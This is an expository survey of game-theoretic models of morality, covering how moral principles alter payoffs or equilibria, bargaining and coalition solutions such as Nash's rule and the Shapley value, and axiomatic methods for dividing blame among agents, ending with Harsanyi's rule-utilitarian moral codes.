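# Formal models of morality in multi-agent cooperative games

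## How a model combines a game, a moral principle and types of agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in 1944. In 1954 Richard Braithwaite used it in a lecture on fair division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply it formally to a problem of ethics. Braithwaite guessed that it might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences. That has not happened, but economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since built many models in which agents with moral principles play games. Some of these models rank the principles by how well the agents who follow them do.

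A formal model of morality in games has three parts. The game describes who acts, what each agent can do, and what each gets from every combination of actions. A moral principle is a rule that changes how an agent values those outcomes, which actions it will consider, or how it reasons when choosing. An agent type is a class of agents who share a principle or disposition, such as selfish or utilitarian agents. Ranking the principles also requires a measure of success.

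### The standard games

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who wrote on the origin of norms, described two soldiers posted at mortars to hold a mountain pass. If both stay, they stop the enemy but will probably be injured. If both flee, the enemy captures both. If one stays and the other flees, the one who stays dies and the other escapes unhurt. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which staying is "cooperate" and fleeing is "defect". The payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's number first.

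| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are material payoffs, meaning what each agent receives in money, fitness or points before any moral concern is considered. Defecting is the dominant action because it gives an agent one point more whatever the other agent does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Yet if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. A game with this structure, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. In this matrix, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

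A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Mutual defection is the only one here. An agent that switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 point to 0, while either agent can gain a point by switching from mutual cooperation. Some games have no equilibrium in which every agent picks a single action, but John Nash proved that any game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one if agents may randomise, for instance by cooperating with probability one third.

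Three other games recur in the literature.

- In the stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag together is best for both and is an equilibrium. So is each settling for hare, because a lone stag hunter goes hungry. The difficulty is trust, since nobody gains by cheating a partner who hunts stag.
- In hawk-dove, two agents contest a resource and each either fights (hawk) or backs down (dove). Minnameier (2025), in *The Economics of Morality and The Fabric of Social Sciences*, sets the prize at 20 and the cost of injury at 40. Two doves then average 10 each, a hawk takes all 20 from a dove, and two hawks average −10. There are equilibria with one hawk and one dove, and a symmetric one in which each agent fights half the time and earns 5.
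- A public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Suppose four people hold 10 points each, and whatever they put into a common pot doubles and comes back in equal shares. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20. One who keeps the 10 while the other three contribute ends with 25, and the contributors with 15.

### Two meanings of "cooperative game"

Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, and studies coalitions and how gains are divided. This technical sense of "cooperative" has little to do with helpfulness. If the two soldiers could sign a contract that an outside authority was sure to enforce, they would both agree to stay, which would end the dilemma. They would still have to decide how to share the gains, which is trivial when the gains are equal and hard when they are not.

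In the everyday sense, a cooperative game is one in which agents can cooperate and would benefit from it, but nothing binds them to do so. The prisoner's dilemma is cooperative in this sense but noncooperative in the technical sense. Most models of moral principles use games of this kind, because a disposition to keep promises makes little difference where an authority enforces every promise. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that the soldiers need something to keep them at their mortars, and that moral norms serve this purpose.

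### Principles that change payoffs

The commonest way to put a principle into a game is to rewrite the numbers. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025), in *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, give the general notation. A game is a list of agents, a set of actions for each agent *i*, and a payoff function *uᵢ*, which assigns *i* a material payoff for every combination of actions. The modeller keeps the agents and actions and puts a second function, *vᵢ*, in place of the first. Its values are moral payoffs: the value an agent puts on an outcome once its moral principle has been applied. One then finds the Nash equilibria of the rewritten game and goes back to the original numbers to see what the agents materially receive. (In Gouri Suresh and Studtmann's own models agents also choose which principle to judge by, a complication that matters for simulations.)

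Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck (2024), in *Morality*, use several such rewritings. Altruism adds a fraction α of the other agent's payoff to one's own:

*v* = (*u*₁ + α*u*₂) / (1 + α)

At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 1 the formula is the plain average of the two payoffs, which they take as the utilitarian case. Empathy moves weight from oneself to the other:

*v* = (1 − ε)*u*₁ + ε*u*₂

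When ε = 1, the agent counts only the other's payoff. Under maximin, which the paper links to the philosopher John Rawls, an outcome's value is the lower of the two payoffs. In the dilemma, the extreme versions of these principles give the following moral payoffs.

| Own action, other's action | Selfish | Average | Other's payoff only | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
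| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent who averages the two payoffs does better by cooperating whether the other player cooperates (2 rather than 1.5) or defects (1.5 rather than 1), so cooperation is dominant. The same holds for an agent who counts only the other's payoff (2 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 1). A smaller weight on the other's payoff is also enough. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it becomes dominant once α exceeds one half, or ε one third.

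Maximin, by contrast, favours cooperating with a cooperator, because the worse-off agent then gets 2 rather than 0. It favours defecting against a defector, because the worse-off agent gets 1 from mutual defection and 0 from lone cooperation. A maximin agent therefore has no reason to exploit a cooperator or to let a defector exploit it. Two such agents face something close to a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, mutual defection remains one, and in a third equilibrium each agent cooperates with probability one third.

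Maximin is also the name of a non-moral rule, under which agents choose the action whose worst result for themselves is least bad. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) examines whether this rule serves the interests of the agents who follow it. In the dilemma, such an agent defects, because the worst result is 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating.

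A modeller can also add a bonus to particular outcomes instead of using a weighted sum. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) defines a moral principle as a function that takes the table of an agent's fitness payoffs and returns a table of rewards to add to it. Its principle of Care rewards, for each action the opponent might take, the reply that leaves the opponent best off. In the dilemma, that reply is always cooperation, which becomes dominant once both rewards exceed 1, the gain from defecting. The principle of Fairness rewards the reply with the most equal payoffs, so it favours cooperating with a cooperator and defecting on a defector. With a large enough reward, it produces the same two equilibria as maximin, although an agent who values equality would give quite different reasons from one who values the welfare of the worst-off.

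The size of the reward is an assumption, because the idea of care doesn't determine it. A Care bonus of half a point leaves the dilemma unchanged. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann also point out that adding a moral value to a selfish one assumes that the two are on the same scale.

### Principles that rule out actions

Some moral demands can be modelled as limits on what agents may do, leaving their preferences unchanged. If both agents are forbidden to defect, only mutual cooperation is left, however selfish they are. A narrower rule forbids only harm. If the agents start from mutual cooperation, this rule excludes a switch to defection because it would cut the other agent's payoff from 2 to 0. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2021), in *Liberalism, rationality, and Pareto optimality*, contrast players who may take any available action with players constrained by a no-harm principle. They prove that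 rational players under their version of the principle reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The proof covers games with any number of players and requires both the rationality and the constraint.

*Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) shows that, in a simple case, a moral principle can produce the same behavior whether it is modeled as a preference or a constraint. Someone would get pleasure *v* from eating grapes, but believes with probability *q* that buying them supports the exploitation of farm workers, a harm of size 1. A person with moral preferences subtracts the expected harm from the pleasure and eats if *q* is no greater than *v*. A person with a moral constraint eats if *q* is no greater than some threshold, and otherwise abstains. If that threshold equals *v*, the two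 behave identically as long as their beliefs stay fixed.

The two people differ when they can get more information. Let *v* be 0.4 and *q* be 0.3, so that both eat, and suppose each could first learn for free whether the grapes are harmless. The person with preferences gains from learning this, because eating only when the grapes are harmless is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, while eating in ignorance is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The person with the rule gets the full 0.4 with a clear conscience by eating in ignorance, and would expect only 0.28 after finding out, so that person prefers not to know. Two models that predict the same choices in a fixed game can therefore give different predictions about what agents will do to avoid learning which game they are in.

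The economist Ken Binmore, whom Minnameier discusses, raises a harder problem for constraints. In game theory, players cannot break the rules of a game, but a soldier who has promised to stay can still break the moral rule and run. If defection remains physically possible, it belongs in the matrix, and deleting it assumes what needs to be explained. Binmore instead treats the moral rule as part of an equilibrium in a larger "game of life", where agents could break it but have no reason to.

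Minnameier adds a property rule to the two original actions in hawk-dove. An agent following the rule fights if it reached the resource first and otherwise backs down. When each agent is equally likely to arrive first, two rule-followers earn an average of 10 each. An agent who always fights a rule-follower, or always backs down, averages 5. Following the rule is therefore the best reply to others who follow it, so the rule needs no outside enforcer. This result depends on hawk-dove payoffs, where the loss from a fight exceeds the value of the prize. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a selfish agent's best reply to a promise-keeper is still to defect.

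### Principles that replace the equilibrium concept

A model can also leave payoffs and actions alone and change what counts as a solution. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its action alone. The economist John Roemer proposed Kantian equilibrium, in which no agent would gain if everyone made the same change. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, applies it to the same dilemma matrix. Mutual cooperation is a Kantian equilibrium because each agent's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if both switched to defection. Mutual defection is not, since both agents would gain by switching together to cooperation.

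This is one form of universalising, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone did the same. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put the same idea into the payoffs and kept Nash equilibrium. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, argues that one can drop Roemer's distinction between what agents want and how they optimise without losing the model's properties, and that the result is simpler and closer to ordinary choice theory. That seems right as a formal matter. Constraints are no easier to distinguish from optimisation rules, since Gouri Suresh and Studtmann list the no-harm approach next to Roemer's as a replacement for Nash equilibrium. The choice among the three devices is partly one of convenience, but it affects what a modeller can claim. For example, Salonia holds that if the principle is part of an agent's preferences, material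 consequences alone no longer measure that agent's welfare.

Some models contain no principle in any of these senses. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, describes a tradition in which modellers represent moral behaviour directly as a strategy in a noncooperative game and test whether that strategy spreads. Critics say this approach often leaves "morality" unspecified. For example, an agent who cooperates out of duty plays the same strategy as one who cooperates out of habit.

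### Who meets whom, and what they can see

An agent's payoff depends on the types of the agents it plays with as well as its own principle. An averaging agent gets 2 when it plays another averaging agent, but 0 when it plays a selfish agent, who gets 3. The model must therefore specify a population, meaning which types of agent exist and in what proportions. Full compliance means that everyone follows the principle being assessed, while under partial compliance some agents, usually selfish ones, do not.

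Whether agents can recognise each other's types also affects which type does better. Suppose a population is half selfish and half maximin, agents are paired at random, and maximin agents cooperate with each other whenever they can. If types are visible, a maximin agent earns 2 by cooperating with its own type and 1 by defecting against selfish agents, for an average of 1.5. Selfish agents meet only defectors and average 1. If types are hidden, cooperating is still the maximin agents' best policy, given that half of those they meet will cooperate too, but selfish partners exploit it. The maximin agents' average falls to 1 and the selfish agents' rises to 2, even though the principle is the same. Avataneo and colleagues begin with the visible case, in which each agent sees the other's preferences before acting, and relax that assumption later.

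Matching can have an equally large effect. Under random matching, an agent's chance of meeting a given type equals that type's share of the population. Under assortative matching, agents meet their own type more often than that. If half the population are unconditional cooperators, such as averaging agents, half are selfish, and *p* is the chance of meeting one's own type, then the cooperators average 2*p* and the selfish agents 3 − 2*p*. The cooperators do better when *p* exceeds three quarters. Under random matching *p* is one half, so they average 1 and the selfish agents average 2. Studtmann and colleagues choose random matching for their main comparison with selfishness because they think assortative matching gives moral rules an unfair advantage. Whether it does so or describes how people actually associate depends on the society being modelled.

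### The optimisation question

With these pieces in place, the question of which principle does best has a general form. Take a distribution of games *G*, a set of candidate principles *M*, and a mix of agent types μ together with a matching rule. Add an objective function *W*, the quantity by which the model ranks principles. For each principle *m*, draw a game *g* from *G*, let the agents play it to equilibrium, and record the material payoffs π. The best principle is the *m* in *M* that maximises

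E[ *W*( π(*g*, *m*, μ) ) ]

where E is the average over games drawn from *G*. Studtmann and colleagues supply a concrete case. Their games have two agents and two actions and look the same from both sides, so four numbers describe each one, and they draw every number at random between −1 and 1. They play 100,000 such games for each pairing of principles and compare average material payoffs, once with both agents following the same principle and once with a selfish partner.

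The score has to be in material payoffs. If moral payoffs counted, a principle could get the highest score by attaching a large bonus to every outcome. The two payoffs can differ: when a selfish partner exploits an averaging agent, the agent's moral payoff is 1.5 and its material payoff is 0.

Each of the other inputs can change the winner. In the dilemma alone, agents who average the two payoffs tie with agents who care only for the other's, since both types cooperate and get 2 points each. A second game, in which each agent may sacrifice 2 points to give the other 1, breaks the tie. Agents who care only for each other both make the sacrifice and get −1 each, while agents who average decline and get 0. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, found that the effects of altruism and universalising also depend on the game. Both improve outcomes in standard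 public goods games but can make cooperation harder to sustain in infinitely repeated games.

Some games have several equilibria. Two maximin agents in the dilemma might earn 2 each, 1 each, or 4/3 each in the equilibrium where they randomise. Studtmann and colleagues treat all equilibria as equally likely, which would give maximin a score of about 1.44 on this game. If agents reliably found the best equilibrium, maximin would score 2 and tie with averaging. The gap between 1.44 and 2 comes entirely from the assumption about how agents coordinate.

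Changing only the objective function can reverse a ranking. When two selfish agents are paired, each gets 1. If an averaging agent replaces one of them, the payoffs become 0 and 3. The average rises from 1 to 1.5, but the lowest payoff falls from 1 to 0, so a modeller who maximises the average will recommend the change, while one who maximises the lowest payoff will not. Other objectives also require principles to survive in a population. Avataneo and colleagues imagine a planner who wants the smallest set of principles that secures every possible gain in social fitness, provided each principle is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it is not displaced when a few agents of another type enter the population.

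A ranking of principles shows which one scores highest given certain games, agents and an objective, but not which one is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates explanatory uses of game theory in ethics, which account for how norms arise and persist, from justificatory ones, which try to show that a norm or institution is warranted. A ranking alone does neither. Someone who thinks a promise binds even when breaking it would raise the average can accept the calculation and still reject the model's assumption that the average should be maximised. Studtmann and colleagues find that one principle wins when everybody follows the same principle and another wins when selfish agents are present. They say that deciding which of the two is correct requires metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

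## Theory of binding agreements: dividing gains and sharing blame

In cooperative game theory, agreements are binding, and the question is which agreement the agents should sign. Theorists usually list a few requirements, or axioms, that a fair or rational division should meet, then prove which division rule meets them all. Unlike a ranking by average payoff, this method needs no population of agents and no objective function, but its conclusions apply only if one accepts the axioms.

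### The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains all the combinations of payoffs the agents could agree on, and a nonagreement point, which is what each gets if talks fail. For the two soldiers at the mountain pass, failure means that both flee and are captured, for a payoff of 1 each. They could agree that both stay, for 2 each, or they could agree on a lottery. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they throw two dice, and the first soldier flees if the total is six or less, while the second flees otherwise. The expected payoffs are 1.25 for the first soldier and 1.75 for the second, so both still prefer the lottery to capture. Infinitely many deals are better than capture for both soldiers, and the bargaining procedure can determine which one they reach. If one soldier can make a single take-it-or-leave-it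 offer, he can claim almost 2.5 and leave the other barely more than 1.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) left out the bargaining process. He assumed two fully rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's tastes, and he set four conditions that a solution must meet. Each condition has moral content if one reads the solution as a fair division.

- Efficiency: the bargainers never settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. Equality is therefore never a reason to waste gains.
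- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same. Past services, promises and status count for nothing unless they show up in the payoffs.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one agent's utility numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement. The numbers record only which gambles an agent would accept, so the rule cannot take into account that a gain matters more to one agent than to the other.
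- Contraction: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stands. Nobody has a claim based on an outcome that nobody was going to choose.

The only rule that meets all four picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the nonagreement payoffs. The proof starts by rescaling both agents' payoffs so that each gains 1 at this outcome. If any feasible outcome had gains totaling more than 2, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1, which is impossible. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains never total more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the rule to choose (1, 1) from the larger set, and contraction requires the same choice from the original set.

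In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter objects without money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. A utilitarian who thought their utility scales were comparable would therefore let Bill keep the ball.

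### Two musicians and the power to threaten

*Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955), the 1954 lecture that brought game theory into ethics, tries to settle a dispute between two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other. Their payoffs on any evening, with Luke's first, are as follows:

| | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
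|---|---|---|
| **Luke silent** | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Luke and Matthew each like playing alone best. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, but Matthew dislikes silence even more than that. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they failed to agree.

Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains the division, which builds on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. The scheme first treats the dispute as a contest in which each player tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. The arbitrator then finds the best outcome for both that preserves the final gap between them. Measuring this gap requires a common unit of utility. Braithwaite got one by assuming that, while the other played safe, each neighbour would gain equally by switching from his own safest strategy to the one that most limits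 the other. With these payoffs, one unit of Luke's utility is worth five sixths of a unit of Matthew's, and the contest ends with both playing. Luke gets 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew 26.

Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt but doubted the unit he used to compare the two musicians' utilities. Braithwaite justified that unit by the geometry of a parabola, an argument that seemed unlikely to persuade the musicians to accept it.

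The better-known objection is that Matthew gets more evenings because he can bear the noise. Nash's rule rewards this even more heavily and gives Luke only one evening in 14. Changing only the nonagreement point, so that failed talks led to silence, would raise Luke's share under Nash's rule from 7% to 31%, even though neither man would enjoy any evening more or less than before. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes John Rawls's denial that "To persons according to their threat advantage" could be the basis of political justice.

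An arbitrator's need to offer Matthew enough to make him sign doesn't explain the division. Even if Luke played every evening, Matthew would get 2/9, twice what he gets when both play. Every way of sharing out the evenings is better for both men than both playing at once, so the threat only affects who gets most of the benefit.

### Gauthier's relative concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a different rule, minimax relative concession, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as part of a theory that derives morality from rational bargaining. An agent's maximum gain is the most it could get from any deal that leaves nobody worse off than no deal. Its relative concession is the fraction of that gain it gives up. The rule picks the outcome where the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

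Under Nash's rule, Luke gives up 46% of his largest possible gain and Matthew gives up 6% of his. Under Gauthier's rule, each gives up 32%, and Luke gets four of every 11 evenings. This division is close to Braithwaite's, and Gauthier's rule doesn't require a common unit of utility.

With two agents, the rule is the same as the solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. They proved that a set of four axioms with monotonicity in place of contraction also singles out one solution. Monotonicity means that an agent must not lose when the options improve in its favour.

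Suppose two partners can reach (75, 75), (100, 0), (0, 100) or any lottery among these, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's and Gauthier's rules both give each partner 75. Now (100, 70) and lotteries that include it also become available. Whatever the first partner receives, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's rule now gives the first partner 100 and the second 70, so the second loses 5 because the options improved. Gauthier's rule gives each about 77.

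In the other case, two people split 100 and both rules give 50 each. Then a cap limits the second person to at most 50. Nash's rule still gives 50 each, since that split already satisfies the cap. Gauthier's rule cuts the second person's share to 33, because it measures concessions against the most each person could get, and the cap halves that amount for the second person. The proportional rule that Braithwaite favoured avoids both problems but is not scale invariant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is clearly best.

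Gauthier also restricted the starting point. Under a proviso he adapted from John Locke, nobody may bargain from an advantage gained by making others worse off. A slave owner, for instance, cannot count ending the whippings as a concession. If the proviso ruled out using noise as leverage, so that bargaining started from silence, Luke's share under Gauthier's rule would rise from 36% to 44%.

The proviso answers much of the objection about threats, but it is a moral demand, and the bargain was supposed to produce the moral demands. Gauthier defends it by arguing that people forced into a weak position have no reason to keep the agreement once the force ends. (He argued separately that rational agents do keep fair agreements.) But a party strong enough to coerce others before the bargain may be able to keep coercing them after it.

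### Coalitions, the core and the Shapley value

With three or more agents, some can strike a deal and leave the others out. A coalitional game lists what every possible group could earn by itself. A division of the total is in the core if no group could earn more on its own than its members receive together. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, instead gives each agent the amount its arrival adds to the group's earnings, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

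Suppose agent 1 owns a workshop that needs one worker, and agents 2 and 3 can both do the job. Any group that contains agent 1 and at least one other agent earns 60, and every other group earns 0. The agents can arrive in six orders. Agent 1 adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first and adds 60 in the other four, for an average of 40. Agent 2 adds 60 only when it arrives second, straight after agent 1, which happens in one of the six orders. The same holds for agent 3, so the Shapley value is (40, 10, 10).

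That division is outside the core because agents 1 and 2 receive 50 between them and could earn 60 without agent 3. Any payment to agent 2 or agent 3 gives the other two agents the same incentive to leave that agent out. The core therefore contains only (60, 0, 0).

Both answers are defensible. The Shapley value gives each worker something because each would have been essential if the other had been missing, while the core gives nothing for a contribution that someone else could make just as well. The core's result also depends on the workers competing. If they sign a binding agreement to work only together, no group smaller than all three agents can earn the 60. The core then allows every division of it, and the Shapley value gives each agent 20. The core can also be empty, as when any two of the three agents can earn 60 and all three together also earn 60. Each pair would have to receive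 at least 60, which requires a total of 90. The Shapley value still gives each agent 20.

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) restates the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole, so nobody may hold anything back for outsiders or for later. Symmetry requires equal shares for agents who add the same amount to every group, regardless of effort or need. Nullity gives nothing to an agent who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires an agent's share of two projects together to equal the sum of its shares of each, so a larger share of one project cannot make up for bad luck in the other.

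They then prove that such credit can reward the worst choice. For example, an engineer could either use a colleague's finished library, adding nothing to a product worth 100, or rewrite the code alone and produce something worth 1. The Shapley value gives the engineer 0 for using the library and 1 for rewriting it. The same holds for every rule that satisfies efficiency, nullity and a weakened form of additivity. A rule that splits the value equally between everyone who could have contributed under some option rewards the better choice, giving the engineer 50 for using the library and 0.5 for rewriting it. However, this rule violates even the weakened additivity and credits someone who contributed nothing to the chosen option.

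### From shares of gain to shares of blame

The same mathematics can divide responsibility for a bad outcome. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each believes that at least 10 others will overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. An earlier definition, by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, measures an agent's blame by how much the agent thought a different action would reduce the chance of harm, and lowers it if that action would have been burdensome. Under this definition, each fisherman's blame is close to zero, although the group killed off the fish.

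Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, for instance by fining anyone who overfished:

group blame = (drop in the probability of harm) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

The number *N* is larger than any of the costs and determines how much they reduce blame. The group's blame is the highest value for any alternative it could have arranged. If no two fishermen share a language, the cost of coordination is high and the blame is small. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. It is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, the requirement that an agent who adds more to the blame of every group gets at least as much blame.

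Their worked example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone thinks good. Five members vote no and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could pressure each other at some cost, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. Her blame is 0.073, out of 0.390 for the group. If changing her vote had cost 500, her blame would be 0.120. If she had instead thought pressure less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317 but hers would rise from 0.073 to 0.079, because her own vote would matter more. A member with her beliefs who voted yes would still get 0.022, because that member could have helped to pressure the others.

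Efficiency is the most doubtful of these axioms when applied to blame. If the fishermen as a group deserve a blame of 1, and all are alike, each deserves 0.01, so the more people join in a wrong, the less blame each deserves. Some legal systems can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole damage, though Friedenberg and Halpern think this reflects more than blameworthiness. They also report an objection by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, to which no ingredient contributes a definite amount.

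*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams whose early decisions affect later ones. The blame to be shared is the difference between the best expected result the team could have achieved and the expected result of its actual behaviour. In one test, four agents lose reward unless at least *m* of them move to the lower level of a graph, and none does. The table gives the total blame each method assigns, as a multiple of the loss, derived from the methods' definitions.

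| Agents needed (*m*) | Each agent's own possible improvement | Core-style limit | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11/15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/15 |

When any one of four agents could have prevented a loss, blaming each agent for what it could have prevented alone assigns total blame of four times the loss. If prevention required at least two agents, this method blames nobody. The core-style method caps each group's blame at the loss that group could have prevented, so it also blames nobody when prevention requires at least two agents. The Shapley value always assigns blame that adds up to exactly the loss.

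Another defect of the Shapley value is that it can assign an agent more blame for helping than for doing nothing. Suppose an agent can override a careless partner. The team earns 5 if the agent does nothing and 6 if it overrides. With an ideal partner, the team would earn 10 without the override and still 6 with it. The agent's Shapley blame is 0.5 for doing nothing and 2 for overriding, although overriding helped. The Shapley value averages over both comparisons, so the agent is judged partly as if its partner had been ideal, in which case overriding would have reduced the team's earnings from 10 to 6.

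Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. No method can distribute the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to those who made no difference, and never blame an agent more for behaving in a way that improves the result. Their own method, average participation, meets a weaker version of the last requirement by leaving part of the loss unassigned. They also require that an investigator's ignorance of how the agents behave never increase anyone's blame. Assigning each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence meets this requirement but leaves even more of the loss unassigned.

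Later work changes what counts as having been able to prevent harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked. The car that was better able to stop bears more responsibility, which is plausible if the snow made the other car less able to stop, but less so if its owner had neglected the brakes. Mu and Najib also let agents weigh expected responsibility against reward when they choose, and show how to compute the resulting equilibria.

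*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter, all-or-nothing test, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. By that test, no single fisherman is responsible for the lake. Work on teams of language-model agents is similarly divided. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for a failed task, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assigns it only to the agent that acted at the first step after which failure was inevitable. The second approach is useful for finding a fault to repair, but it is hard to accept as an account of blame because it clears every other agent whose earlier mistakes made the last one decisive.

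### What axioms can settle, and those who bring nothing

An axiomatic proof can show people that their convictions conflict. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that someone who wants blame to add up to the loss, and also wants never to penalise an improvement, cannot have both while keeping the other two demands. The proof does not show which to give up. It also takes the description of the game as given, and much of the moral disagreement is about that description. The shares depend as much on whether the musicians' talks start from noise or silence, and on whether workers may form a union, as on the choice of rule.

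The description of the game also determines who the players are. If a fourth agent who can do no work and owns nothing joins the workshop, its Shapley value is 0 by nullity. It also gets 0 in the core, because the other three could earn the full 60 without it. An equal division would give each of the four 15, but it violates nullity and lies outside the core. In a two-person bargain, by contrast, an agent with nothing to offer but a veto can still get half, because the deal requires its consent. These rules reward the power to add to the gains or to block them, and animals, future generations and some people with severe disabilities may have neither. Gauthier accepted that they fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

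Many philosophers think this counts against the whole approach. Martha Nussbaum, in a text hosted by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), criticises the idea that we should expect to gain from cooperating with others, and turns to an older tradition of human fellowship in Grotius and other natural-law thinkers. Some bargaining theorists add a guaranteed minimum to Nash's rule, but that protects only people who are already parties to the bargain. Rawls removed threats by having the parties choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Nussbaum still counts him among those who rely on the social contract's basic assumptions. A veil of ignorance also protects people who contribute nothing only if the parties must allow that they might be among them.

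## Theory of moral codes: one rule chosen for a whole group

The game theorist John Harsanyi asked what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, where each has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Molavi Vasséi explains in *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game* that this assumption, combined with standard axioms of rational choice under risk, leads to a purely utilitarian measure of social welfare. Harsanyi used this measure to choose a moral code for a whole society, meaning a set of prohibitions and duties that limits what people may do but lets them choose among the permitted actions.

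### Harsanyi's two stages

In the first stage of Harsanyi's model, society picks a code *M*, which leaves each agent a set of permitted strategies. In the second, the agents play, and each pursues its own interests within the permitted set. If *F*(*M*) is the outcome of play under the code and *W* is expected social utility, the best code is the one that maximises

*W*( *F*(*M*) )

A code's score depends on how people will behave under it, which may be much worse than the best behaviour it permits. In the soldiers' dilemma, a code with no rules permits both soldiers to stay, but selfish soldiers would both flee, for a total of 2. A code that forbids fleeing produces a total of 4.

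A stricter code is not always better. In the public goods game where four people hold 10 points each and whatever they put into the pot doubles, suppose a code requires everyone to put in at least *k* points. Selfish agents put in exactly *k*, and each ends with 10 + *k*, so the best minimum would be the full 10. But if teaching, enforcing and obeying the rule takes *k*²/10 points from each person, each ends with 10 + *k* − *k*²/10, which peaks at 12.5 when *k* = 5. A duty to contribute everything would leave each person with 10, the same as having no code. Harsanyi had burdens of this kind in mind. *Universalization and altruism* (Laslier, 2021) reports that he wanted constraints flexible enough to avoid the intolerable demands he thought act utilitarianism would make.

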